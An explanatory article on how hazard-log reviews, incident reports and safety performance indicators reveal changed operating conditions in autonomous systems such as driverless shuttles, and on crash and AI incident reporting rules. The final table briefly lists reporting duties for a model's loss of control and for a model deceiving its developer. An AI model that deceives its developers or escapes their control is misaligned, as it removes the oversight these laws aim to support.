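# How incident records and hazard-log reviews reveal changed operating conditions in autonomous systems

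## Hazard logs and the assumptions they record

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions without human control, such as a driverless taxi or a delivery robot that finds its own way around an office. Before an operator puts such a system into service, engineers work out what could go wrong, how often it is likely to happen and how much harm it would cause. They record their answers in a hazard log, which the operator maintains for as long as the system runs.

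The frequencies in a hazard log are estimates, and each one holds only while the roads, weather, users and software stay as they were when somebody made it. Any of these can change without anyone telling the people who keep the log. Operators often discover such changes by comparing accidents, near misses, security breaches and audit findings with what the log had led them to expect.

### Hazard, incident, near miss, accident

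The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a vocabulary for engineers who assess autonomous systems, defines a hazard as a condition of a system that can develop into an accident through ordinary events, without any further failure. An accident is an unintended event or series of events that causes harm. An incident seriously reduces safety margins without leading to an accident, and a near miss is an incident in which people escaped harm narrowly or by luck.

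The same fault can lead to a hazard, an incident, a near miss or an accident. Suppose the software of a driverless shuttle sometimes mistakes a person in a dark raincoat for part of the background. While the road is empty, this is only a hazard. If the shuttle drives over a pedestrian crossing just after someone has stepped onto the far end, nobody has to move, but the margin that the designers counted on is gone, so this is an incident. It would be a near miss if the pedestrian were two metres further on and jumped back, and an accident if they were too slow to get clear.

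Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, draws the practical conclusion in HSE's *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004): since luck so often settles the outcome, a harmless event is as much worth investigating as a harmful one. It is also easier to investigate, because witnesses with no injured colleague and no lawsuit in view tend to tell the truth. (HSE uses "near miss" more widely, for any event that could have caused injury or ill health and did not.)

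Counts of such events mean little without the exposure, which is the amount of operation in which an event could have happened. Two near misses in ten thousand kilometres is a rate a thousand times higher than two in ten million. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) expresses frequency as the number of mishaps, its word for accidents, divided by a stated exposure such as flight hours, missile firings or miles driven. The department amended the standard in September 2023, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec.

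A system's operating conditions are all the aspects of its surroundings and use that its safety assessment depends on. For automated vehicles, engineers write some of them down as the operational design domain, which describes the road types, speeds, weather and so on in which the vehicle is meant to drive. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, treat such a description as a set of assumptions and want each one stated explicitly. If the description leaves something out, the system may meet situations that nobody analysed.

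### What the log holds

The UK Ministry of Defence suggests a structure for hazard logs in ASEMS's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), part of its online manual of safety procedures for equipment projects. The log first describes the system, its scope of use, its safety requirements and the scales the project uses to grade severity and frequency. It then lists accidents, each with a reference number, a short description, a severity category, probability targets, and the hazards and sequences of events that can cause it.

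The part on hazards is the longest. Each entry describes the functions or components involved and their state when the hazard exists. It gives the severity of the related accident and both the target and predicted probabilities. It also states whether the risk needs further reduction, what the options are, and what the project did or why it did nothing, with a reference to the full analysis. A short statement of the system's current risk class follows the hazards, along with a journal of entries, analyses and committee minutes. Many logs also have a status field. In ASEMS's *Hazard Log*, a shorter guide, this field shows whether an entry is newly opened, waiting for someone to confirm its controls, or "ALARP" ("as low as reasonably practicable", the British test for having reduced a risk far enough).

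The American minimum is similar, but the Department of Defense also requires the initial risk assessment to stay on file as a fixed baseline, next to the target and any later assessments. Readers can then see whether an estimate has changed.

Neither set of fields has a separate place for the assumptions behind a frequency. The Ministry requires projects to record these assumptions, but ASEMS's *Risk Estimation* (2021) places them in the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A reviewer who reads only the log may therefore see the frequency without the conditions under which it was true.

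Frequency and severity together give the risk class. Severity in the Ministry's scheme runs from negligible (at most one minor injury) through marginal (one severe injury, say) and critical (a single death) to catastrophic (multiple deaths). Frequency has six grades, and the project reads the class off a grid like this one:

| | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable | Incredible |
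|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A | A | B | C | C |
| Critical | A | A | B | C | C | D |
| Marginal | A | B | C | C | D | D |
| Negligible | B | C | C | D | D | D |

Class A risks are intolerable unless there are exceptional reasons for the activity. Class B risks are undesirable, and a project should accept them only when reducing them is impracticable. Class C risks are tolerable with the endorsement of the project's safety committee, and Class D risks are tolerable with normal project reviews. ASEMS also sets monitoring by class, with continuous monitoring for B and regular reviews for C. If engineers set a hazard's frequency too low, it therefore gets less of the attention that might expose the mistake.

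Even the lowest likelihood grade, "incredible", depends on assumptions, because it means that an event is extremely unlikely to occur at all "given the assumptions recorded about the domain and the system".

### Why a doubled rate can leave the class unchanged

The Ministry explains in ASEMS's *Safety Risk Matrices* that adjacent bands typically differ by a factor of ten when a grid has numbers on its axes. A rate of 2 per million kilometres can therefore double twice, to 8, and stay in a band that runs from 1 to 10. If a rate is equally likely to lie anywhere in such a band on a logarithmic scale, doubling it leaves the frequency grade unchanged about 70% of the time (1 − log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.70).

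A hazard can also move to a different probability band without changing its risk class. In the grid above, a critical accident that goes from improbable to remote stays in class C. Probability and severity bands usually each span a factor of ten, so the risk within one cell can vary by a factor of 100. Some probability bands are much wider. In the Department of Defense's example levels, "remote" covers probabilities from one in a million to one in a thousand.

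The bands are wide because early estimates are rough, sometimes for events that have never happened, and a rough estimate still usually falls in the right band. The grid is therefore reasonable for sorting hazards by importance, but poor for detecting that a hazard has become twice as common. To detect that change, an operator has to record the estimated frequency itself, with its exposure, and compare those figures over time.

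### When to open the log again

Under SMP11, project staff should update the log when they identify a relevant hazard or possible accident, whether through formal analysis or because the design, a procedure or the operating environment changed. They should also update it after a relevant incident, including one during a test or demonstration, and when they receive further information about known hazards or events, or new safety documents are issued. ASEMS also calls for reviews "at regular intervals", without specifying the interval. Staff keep every hazard in the log. When they close one, they mark it "out of scope" or "not considered credible" and give the justification, so they can reopen the entry if the justification fails.

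A change in the operating environment prompts an update only if the people who keep the hazard log hear about it, which is why regular review matters. The American standard, as quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 8 "Manage Life-Cycle Risk"*, calls for procedures to make risk managers aware of changes to interfaces, users, hardware, software and missions, for example by including them in configuration control, the process that approves changes to a system.

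The British policy directs teams to record accidents, incidents and near misses and to use them to keep risk assessments valid, but only where the product's performance "results in harm to individuals or damage to the environment". This leaves an odd gap, because a near miss by definition harms nobody. HSE is clearer, saying that all adverse events, including harmless ones, should lead to a review of the risk assessment.

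### An entry for a driverless shuttle

The following entry is an invention, but its fields are the usual ones.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Shuttle fails to yield at a pedestrian crossing |
| Possible accident | Shuttle strikes a pedestrian |
| Severity | Critical (a single death) |
| Assumed frequency | 0.5 per million km |
| Controls | Cameras and laser scanners; reduced speed near mapped crossings; a remote operator who can stop the vehicle |
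| Status | Open |

The figure means one failure to yield in every two million kilometres. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, and the grid strictly applies to accidents, so the operator also needs to estimate how many failures end in a collision before using the grid to find a risk class.

The 0.5 depends on at least four assumptions. For example, the engineers assumed that the shuttle would drive one kilometre in ten in rain, when its sensors detect people less reliably. If that share grows, the average rate rises, even though the shuttle performs exactly as before in both wet and dry weather.

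They also assumed that pedestrians mostly wait at the kerb until the shuttle slows. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of an autonomous shuttle bus in a pedestrianised area. They advise its designers to list children and adults separately, because a single entry for "people" can hide differences that affect safety.

The test results behind the figure came from one version of the software and strictly describe only that version. The engineers also assumed that every failure to yield reaches the log. If passengers, pedestrians and remote operators report only half of these failures, the true rate is twice the recorded one.

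### Four reasons for a rising rate

Suppose the recorded rate has risen after a year. The system may have changed, for instance through an update that made the software slower to recognise people. The surroundings may have changed, for instance because a school opened beside the route. The use may also have changed. If the operator moved the shuttle to a street with twice as many crossings, the same failure rate per crossing would give twice the rate per kilometre. Or only the reporting may have changed. If the operator added a "report a problem" button to the passenger app, the recorded rate could rise while the shuttle failed as often as before, and rolling back the software would not fix anything.

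Collisions between aircraft and wildlife, mostly birds, show how hard the four can be to separate in practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) shows that reported strikes at airports certificated for passenger service rose from 12.70 per 100,000 aircraft movements in 2000 to 41.29 in 2024.

The aircraft had changed. Modern jets have quieter engines, which makes them harder for birds to detect and avoid. The FAA compares this to electric cars, which hit pedestrians more often than noisier cars do, and the comparison is also relevant to a quiet shuttle. The surroundings had changed too, as the combined population of 36 large North American bird species grew by an estimated 62% over about three decades. Use also changed. Movements at these airports rose 4% in 2024, which adds to the number of strikes but does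 not by itself raise the rate per movement.

Changes in reporting seem to explain much of the rest. Strikes that damaged the aircraft, which are harder to overlook than those that leave only a smear on the fuselage, rose only 4%, from 1.40 to 1.46 per 100,000 movements. The average mass of the birds in the reports fell from 0.76 kg to 0.27 kg over the same years, which fits a growing habit of reporting harmless strikes by small birds. The FAA also interprets the figures this way.

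Even so, the flat damage rate hides a real change. The FAA credits wildlife control at airports with keeping the rate steady near the ground while large birds multiplied. Above 1,500 feet, where those measures do not reach, damaging strikes became significantly more frequent. At general aviation airports, which serve mainly private and business flying, the rate of damaging strikes rose by 77%.

The shuttle's operator could run a similar check on events the vehicle records automatically, such as emergency braking near a crossing. The number of these events recorded does not depend on anyone's willingness to report them.

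### Records and on-board detection

Learning from records is slow because somebody has to notice and report an event, and somebody else has to investigate it and compare the findings with the hazard log. This takes days at best and often months. A vehicle that drives into sudden heavy rain must respond within seconds, so designers rely on sensors and software that detect, while the system runs, that it is leaving its operational design domain.

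Hawkins and colleagues describe a car approved for rain up to a certain intensity. The car has no instrument made for checking that limit, so its designers use the automatic wipers' rain sensor and treat the switch to rapid wiping as the boundary. The wipers switch before the rain reaches the approved maximum, so the error is on the safe side. Other boundaries are harder to check because sensors lag, drift and age, and some conditions are hard to classify, such as sleet for a farm robot approved for rain but not snow. Near a limit, a system can also switch rapidly between classifying conditions as inside and outside the approved range.

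A sensor of this kind can detect only the crossing of a limit that someone has defined. It will register a downpour, but not that ordinary rain, always within the limit, now accounts for a quarter of the year's kilometres, or that children from the new school have started running across in front of the shuttle. The people who keep the records have to find such changes. Hawkins and colleagues call this work operational safety management and leave it outside their guidance. The sensor can still contribute to it. If the operator stores the rain readings, engineers can work out what share of its kilometres the shuttle drove in the rain and check the one-in-ten assumption before a near miss occurs.

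## A safety-case template that requires incident and hazard-log review

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) makes comparing incident records with the hazard log part of the argument that a system is safe. Operators can easily postpone this comparison because on most days nothing seems to have changed, but neglecting it leaves a gap in the safety argument. The authors wrote the templates at Adelard, a London safety consultancy, for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a research agency of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD).

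### The claim that a system will stay safe

A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as "the shuttle is acceptably safe on this route". No single test could confirm this, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. In an example from Koopman (2021), the claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians rests on three others: that the vehicle detects pedestrians, that it steers around them, and that it stops if it cannot. Each needs its own tests, simulations or analysis, and the engineers must also argue that the three together are enough to support the original claim.

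Most of the Adelard templates deal with a system as its makers first deliver it, including its requirements, hazard analysis and sensors. Section 10 deals with the years after delivery. Its top claim is that the deployed system will continue to be safe and effective, and three claims about change support it.

The operator first has to show that the agreed changes are adequate. The people affected must have accepted each change, and someone must have worked out what else it affects. For example, if engineers retrain the shuttle's pedestrian-recognition software, its separate safety monitor may need changing too.

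Then the operator has to show that it implements and deploys the changes correctly. The paper considers established methods sufficient for ordinary software but calls for additional checks on machine-learning components, including tests that the new version performs as well as the old one. It also suggests releasing an update to a few vehicles first. Two versions may then share the road for a while, so the operator has to show that they interact safely.

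The remaining claim is that the "change infrastructure" is adequate, meaning that the organisation can recognise when a change is needed and carry it out. Hazard-log review belongs under this claim. Some changes are urgent, such as the response to a failed component or an attack. Security updates take longer, and changes in maintenance or the law take longer still.

In a safety case of this kind, Bloomfield and colleagues want operators to weigh the risk of updating the system against the risk of leaving it unchanged. Leaving it unchanged may be riskier if someone has found a critical flaw or the operating environment has changed.

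### Where changes come from

The template divides sources of change into two groups. One consists of events and lessons from experience:

- incident and accident records and post-event analysis, covering security breaches as well as failures
- changes in the operating environment, such as weather, climate or competition for the same space
- new laws, regulations, standards or best practice
- in-service audits and reports of non-compliance

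The other group follows the system's life cycle and includes upgrades to software, models or hardware, as well as maintenance, obsolete parts and disposal. The list is not meant to be complete, and experts in each field are expected to adapt it.

McDermid and Parsons (2023), in *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations*, describe a change that would be easy to miss with such a list, because the machine causes it. If a farm vehicle's software always picks the same route over rough ground, the vehicle may gradually churn that route into impassable mud. The risk grows even though the software has not changed and the weather may not have either.

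Bloomfield and colleagues want operators to look actively for potential changes through periodic reviews and internal audits. For example, operators would review the log and the incident reports to check whether each assumed frequency is still right. The 135-page document contains no further detail about the check itself.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason a claim might not hold. Engineers often have such doubts without writing them down. Bloomfield and colleagues record them in the safety case, beside the claims they could undermine.

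They distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. Suppose the shuttle's operator claims that its staff will notice any change that affects safety. If a school opened beside the route and nobody updated the log for five months, that is a rebutting defeater. If all incident reports come from remote operators, who see only what the cameras show, that is an undercutting defeater, because the claim has less support even though the staff may have noticed everything important so far.

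The template attaches a defeater to the framework for updating the system, namely that something may change that nobody had thought to look for. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest answering it with the results of periodic reviews, experience from earlier changes, and compliance with standards. They say the minutes of regular safety meetings may be enough for the reviews. They acknowledge that some standards for autonomous vehicles are still immature and that the industry has no agreed practice in some areas.

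The hazard-log review therefore has two uses. It can find a change, and its records support the claim that the operator would find the next one. The second use is less convincing because minutes prove only that people met. If a committee has recorded "no change" for three years, the system may be stable or the committee may be missing changes. One set of minutes showing that reviewers found and corrected a wrong assumption would be better evidence than several that report no change.

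### Who attends and what they bring

Bloomfield and colleagues expect the operator to already have a safety management system, meaning the procedures, roles and habits an organisation uses to keep its operations safe. They cite as an example a UK MOD procedure whose current version, *In-Service Safety Management System* (2021), includes a "comparison of achievement with expectations" among its regular tasks. Combined with the ministry's guidance on committees and audits and with McDermid and Parsons' paper, this is enough to design a review for the shuttle.

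UK MOD's *Safety Committee* (2024) requires five people to be present for a committee to make safety decisions: the person with formally delegated responsibility for safety, the safety manager, a representative of the design organisation, a representative of the customer and the author of the safety case report. If any of them is absent, the meeting can still go ahead, but nobody may act on its decisions until the absent members agree.

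Users and maintenance specialists are on the longer list of suggested members but not among these five. This weakens a review of frequencies, because remote operators and mechanics are often the first to see small failures. The ministry lets projects enlarge the quorum, and the shuttle's operator would benefit from adding a user and a maintenance specialist.

The safety manager brings a hazard log report, which is a snapshot of the log on a given date. The committee also needs all incident, accident and near-miss reports since the last meeting, the latest audit findings, the distance driven and a list of changes to software, maps and routes. McDermid and Parsons add a regular report on whether the system is meeting its safety targets. The manufacturer may hold some of the data for that report, so the operator should agree on access in advance.

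After an incident, staff should preserve the software and configuration of the shuttle and the surrounding infrastructure, including any other autonomous machines on the site. Otherwise an update may overwrite the failed version before anyone has studied it. Bloomfield and colleagues list poor support for accident investigation as a separate defeater, and propose building in suitable logging from the start.

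### Questions for each entry

The reviewers then go through the log one entry at a time. For the shuttle's failure to yield at crossings, with its assumed frequency of 0.5 per million kilometres, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Question | Where to look | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| How often did it happen, and over what distance? | Incident reports, distance records | No failures in 400,000 km |
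| Do the assumed conditions still hold? | Rain sensor data, route changes | 25% of the distance was in rain, not 10% |
| Which version does the figure describe? | Change records | The version before the last two updates |
| Has reporting changed? | Reporting procedures, passenger app | New "report a problem" button since March |
| How often did the controls have to act? | Records of remote stops | Nine stops near crossings; engineers expected two |

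No failures in 400,000 kilometres is the most likely result at the assumed rate, but it would not be surprising even at four times that rate. A reviewer who read only the first line would therefore leave the entry unchanged even if the rate had risen that much. For a rare event, the answers to the other questions will often show a change sooner.

The last line of the table matters because a control can hide the problem it is meant to handle. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020), a post on Koopman's Safe Autonomy blog, describes a vehicle with two computers, either of which can take over if the other crashes. If one crashes every ten minutes, a passenger may ride all day without noticing. But if the safety calculation assumed one crash a year, both computers will fail together much sooner than expected.

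Reviewers should also ask where each figure came from. McDermid and Parsons note that autonomous machines often come with a general safety case, which the operator may need to adapt to the site. For example, the assumed rate at which pedestrians step into the road may come from a different town.

### Looking for hazards with no entry

To find hazards missing from the log, reviewers have to start from the incident reports and match each event to an entry, because questions about existing entries won't reveal what was left out. If an event matches no entry, the log is incomplete. Reviewers should also check entries that were previously closed as "not considered credible", in case one of those hazards has since occurred.

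Some missing hazards involve no fault. McDermid and Parsons warn that several machines can each work as specified and still create danger together or in combination with people. For example, a delivery robot waiting at the kerb for the shuttle to pass might hide a child who is about to cross. Neither machine would report an error, so reviewers should ask the staff who work near the machines what has seemed odd. McDermid and Parsons also want operators to anticipate foreseeable misuse, such as people "playing chicken" in front of a vehicle.

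Koopman proposes counting surprises, meaning situations missing from the requirements or the description of the operational design domain. He excludes ordinary software bugs. If surprises become more frequent, the system may be handling unfamiliar situations less well, or its surroundings may have changed. The count is useful only if staff investigate odd behaviour even when it is harmless.

### Decisions, signatures and dates

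For each entry, the committee can keep the frequency, correct it, ask for a change to the system, or restrict how the system operates. McDermid and Parsons give the example of barring a machine from parts of a site after someone finds a fault in its autonomy. If the shuttle's reviewers doubt its performance in rain, they could keep it in the depot on wet days until engineers have tested the current software.

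The minutes should record who was present, what they discussed, what advice specialists gave and what the committee decided. They should also include any challenges to the safety argument and the committee's response. UK MOD strengthened its guidance on dissenting views after a recommendation from the inquiry into Ajax, the British Army's troubled armoured vehicle programme. Recording such challenges is useful in a review of frequencies because a mechanic's doubt may be the only sign of a change.

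Either all committee members sign the reviewed document, or the minutes record a recommendation that the authorised person sign it. The committee advises the person with delegated responsibility, who makes the decision, so one identifiable person accepts the risk if a hazard turns out to be twice as frequent as expected. Under the ASEMS procedure, only the log's administrator can edit entries, so someone must also tell the administrator what was decided.

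The ministry does not fix how often the committee meets, and it accepts longer gaps once a system is in service and stable. Even then, members must consider whether the system or its use is changing and look for evidence that it is less safe than predicted. A British military aviation rule, *RA5013 Issue 2*, calls for a safety panel every six months to review whether the safety assessment is still valid. Six months would be a reasonable starting interval for the shuttle.

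An operator should hold the six-monthly meeting early after a serious event. UK MOD calls for a review of the in-service arrangements when someone modifies the equipment, when its use changes and when new legislation applies to equipment already in service. For the shuttle, an accident, a near miss or a new school on the route should also bring the meeting forward.

Auditors check whether the reviews take place and lead to action, rather than whether the frequencies are still right. Under the UK MOD's *System Audit (Audit Management and Initiation)* (2022), teams should audit each element of their safety management system at least every three years, but no more than once every six months, to avoid "audit fatigue". They should audit more often after accidents, incidents or large numbers of earlier failings. The lead auditor must be independent of the work under audit but need not be an expert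 on the equipment, and can bring in people who are.

Some of this is becoming law for vehicle manufacturers. A United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It requires manufacturers to maintain audited safety management systems that cover the full life cycle, and to continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform (UN News, 2026). Germany and the UK have also proposed an addition to an older regulation on automated driving, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). Manufacturers would have to show the authorities at least every three years that their safety management systems still comply.

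### Continuous checks with safety performance indicators

Six months is a long time for a shuttle that receives new software every few weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues list as a defeater the possibility that changes are "too frequent" for the framework. They propose monitoring the system's performance continually and defining in advance how far its parameters may change.

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, provides a way to do such monitoring. It first appeared in April 2020. The second edition, published in March 2022, revised its requirements for risk assessment and hazard logs, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* explains. The third added self-driving trucks in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The American National Standards Institute's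 web store lists the third edition as the most recent, under the title UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023).

The standard relies on safety performance indicators. Safe Autonomy's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines one as a metric with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case and based on measurement, not theory. When the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false and someone has to correct the safety case. A measure of how smoothly a vehicle takes corners is a safety performance indicator only if a claim in the safety case depends on it.

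The shuttle's operator could start with the assumption about rain. The claim is that the shuttle drives at most a tenth of its distance in rain. The metric is the percentage of the fleet's kilometres over the past twelve months that were driven while the sensors detected rain, and the threshold is 10%. A three-month window would show a change sooner, but it would also trigger an alarm every wet autumn.

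Suppose tests found 0.3 failures to yield per million kilometres in dry weather and 2.3 in rain. If the shuttle drives a tenth of its distance in rain, the average is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.5, the figure in the log. If it drives a quarter in rain, the average is 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 2.3 = 0.8. The operator can correct the entry without waiting for the shuttle to fail to yield.

This is a leading indicator because it warns of harm before it occurs. Lagging indicators count events that have already happened, such as collisions. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that relying on lagging indicators alone is not acceptable under UL 4600. The standard also highly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with later lagging results. For example, if the share of distance driven in rain rises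 to a quarter but failures to yield do not increase over several years, the engineers may have overestimated the effect of rain.

Sometimes only the whole fleet's records can show a violation of the safety case. If the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be within that limit. Koopman advises checking the fleet's history to see whether the incident is part of a trend.

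Once an indicator crosses its threshold, the operator has to find the cause and respond in proportion to the added risk. Ratiu and colleagues list responses such as lowering speeds, shrinking the operating area and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. The operator may also have to update the software, the safety case or the indicators themselves. UL 4600 requires records of which version each measurement describes, so that engineers do not average an old version's results with a new one's.

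Periodic review is still needed alongside continuous indicators, because a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. In a large safety case, engineers can also attach indicators to only some of the claims.

### Objections to the template

Bloomfield and colleagues do not state how large a difference between the hazard log and the incident record should count as a change. If the log assumes one failure in two million kilometres and the shuttle has two in the first million, reviewers have no statistical rule for deciding whether this is bad luck or a wrong assumption. The document does use statistics elsewhere, but not for the hazard log. One example uses 110 disengagements (occasions when the automated driving stopped and a human took over) in 1.4 million miles to derive a claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. UL 4600 does not settle the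 matter either, since the right threshold depends on the vehicle and its safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues come closest to an answer when they describe their templates as scaffolding for engineers and not forms to fill in. That is fair, but two committees with the same records could still reach opposite conclusions.

The template also depends heavily on expert judgement. The authors want suitably qualified and experienced people to do the reviews, and they consider a defeater resolved once engineers judge that it is no longer a significant source of doubt. They say that methods for calculating the remaining doubt are still very much a research topic. As a safeguard, they want doubts written down where others can challenge them, and they opened their own templates to challenge at two workshops with outside experts from the United States and Germany. They also suggest building a case against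 the claim and checking whether the claim still holds.

This makes poor judgement easier to spot, but it cannot help with a change that none of the experts imagined. Ratiu and colleagues propose a check that depends less on opinion, which is to monitor the indicators with further indicators called meta-SPIs. One of these records any loss that occurred when no indicator lower in the safety case had crossed its threshold. The shuttle's committee could do the same for its reviews by checking, after every accident, whether the hazard was missing from the log or the committee had judged its frequency correct at the last review. Several such cases would be strong evidence that the reviews do not work, although it would come after the harm.

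Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a framework for handling change must itself be able to change, because laws, methods and organisations do. The operator then needs a process for changing the framework, and another for changing that process, so the argument can start to become recursive. To avoid this, they limit their claims to changes to the framework for the system and the framework for its supporting infrastructure.

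They do not justify stopping there, but the choice is sensible. They expect the supporting infrastructure to change much more slowly than the vehicles, because many organisations have to agree, and an outside audit every few years can probably keep up. The meta-SPIs have the same difficulty. Ratiu and colleagues call their set an incomplete starting point, so an operator who adopts it would still need people to check whether the indicators are the right ones.

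## Which events get reported, and which are missing from the record

A hazard-log review can only use events that somebody recorded. Suppose an update makes a driverless shuttle fail to yield to pedestrians twice as often, but they all get out of the way in time. If the company running the shuttle records only collisions, its reviewers will find no entries, just as they did before the update. If the company also records each time a remote operator had to stop the shuttle near a crossing, the reviewers might notice the change within weeks.

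Operators can set their internal reporting thresholds as low as they like, but regulators, researchers and other operators mostly see what the law requires a company to report. Under most laws in force in December 2026, companies must report an event only if it has caused harm.

### The US order on automated-vehicle crashes

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator of vehicle safety, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. The current version of its order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, took effect on 16 June 2025.

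The order covers vehicles that drive themselves, such as robotaxis, and cars with "Level 2" assistance, which steer and control their speed while a human driver supervises. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, written in 2026 to justify renewing the order, lists the thresholds. A company has five days to report a crash in which someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was hit. For self-driving vehicles, this also includes crashes after which a vehicle needed towing.

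A company must report a milder crash of its self-driving vehicle by the fifteenth of the following month if it expects the damage to exceed $1,000, if its vehicle was the only one involved, or if its vehicle ran into something. Earlier versions of the order covered every crash of a self-driving vehicle, so the current version mainly leaves out light bumps in which another driver hits the self-driving vehicle.

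The omitted crashes can reveal a change in the vehicle's software, even though the other driver is often at fault. If new software makes the vehicle brake sharply for shadows, drivers behind will run into it more often, mostly at low speed, and much of the increase would now fall below the reporting threshold. The amendment also makes older and newer counts hard to compare, because a drop in reports after June 2025 may come from the new threshold alone. The order does not require reports of near misses.

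The crash data have gaps too, and NHTSA lists these gaps on the web page where it publishes the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Companies do not have to state how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Companies also report only the crashes they know about. A robotaxi usually sends its operator detailed data at once, while the maker of a privately owned car may hear of a crash only if the owner gets in touch. A manufacturer with good data links to its vehicles can therefore look more dangerous than one without them.

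Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the crash narrative. NHTSA still receives these fields, but outside readers would need them to tell a change in the software from a change in its surroundings.

### A crash report and a news story

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV during school drop-off hours, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened investigation PE26001. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and the car had no safety operator on board. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries.

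Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day and filed the mandatory report five days later, on 28 January. NHTSA opened an investigation that day, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. It is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to the speed limit, and how it behaved after the impact. In hazard-log terms, a single report was enough to raise the question of whether the designers had treated the school run as an operating condition with its own hazards.

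NHTSA opened another investigation of Waymo, PE25013, after learning from media reports that one of the company's cars had driven past a stopped school bus. The car hit nobody, so the order did not require Waymo to report the event, which turned out to be one of many.

Driverless cars can also cause harm without hitting anything. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a letter of 8 July 2026 in which NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. Such a delay may harm a patient, but the order does not require anyone to report it unless there is also a crash.

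### British and UN plans for vehicles in use

*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022), written at the consultancy TRL for Britain's Department for Transport, proposes a much lower threshold. Its monitoring scheme would collect collisions, near misses, safety-related violations such as running a red light, and even violations that only hold up traffic. It would therefore record a car that illegally passed a stopped school bus.

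Perren and colleagues distinguish these single events from safety performance indicators, which an analyst derives from them. To turn near misses into an indicator, the analyst removes false alarms, sorts the rest by conditions that affect risk, and divides by exposure, for example per million miles. Near misses yield far more data than collisions do. Perren and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established how well the leading indicators predict harm, and that nobody can until the vehicles are on the road. They therefore want data collection to start as early as possible.

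They also warn against relying on the vehicles' own data. A shuttle that fails to detect a pedestrian will not log a near miss. Reports from police and the public can fill some of these gaps.

A companion report, Perren (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, explains how a regulator could use the results. Manufacturers would compile the data for each deployment, and the regulator would combine them across the country. A sudden rise in collisions with one group of road users would then prompt an investigation. If the same problem appeared at several manufacturers, the approval rules probably have a gap, whereas a problem at a single company may be that company's failure to comply. According to Perren, the regulator should not always wait for a second company to report the problem, since a fault in one deployment may foreseeably affect the others. The regulator might also change the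 trigger thresholds for monitoring as a result, so a threshold that excludes too many events can be revised.

The reporting duty in the UN regulation of June 2026 on fully driverless vehicles also goes beyond crashes.

### Reporting laws for AI systems

Laws on AI systems cover many more kinds of harm than the American crash order, but most begin to apply at a similar point. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and deadlines.

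| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Standing General Order | Crash with the automated system in use, above the thresholds | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | No |
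| California, SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after loss of control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only the deception clause |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours | Only the deception clause |

Two of these rules have yet to take full effect. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the 72-hour deadline and a starting date of 1 January 2027. Article 73 concerns systems the AI Act calls high-risk, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Few companies are likely to file reports under Article 73 before those dates.

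SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, the most capable ones. Its clause on theft requires a developer to report stolen model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, only once the theft has led to a death or an injury. The clause on loss of control has the same condition.

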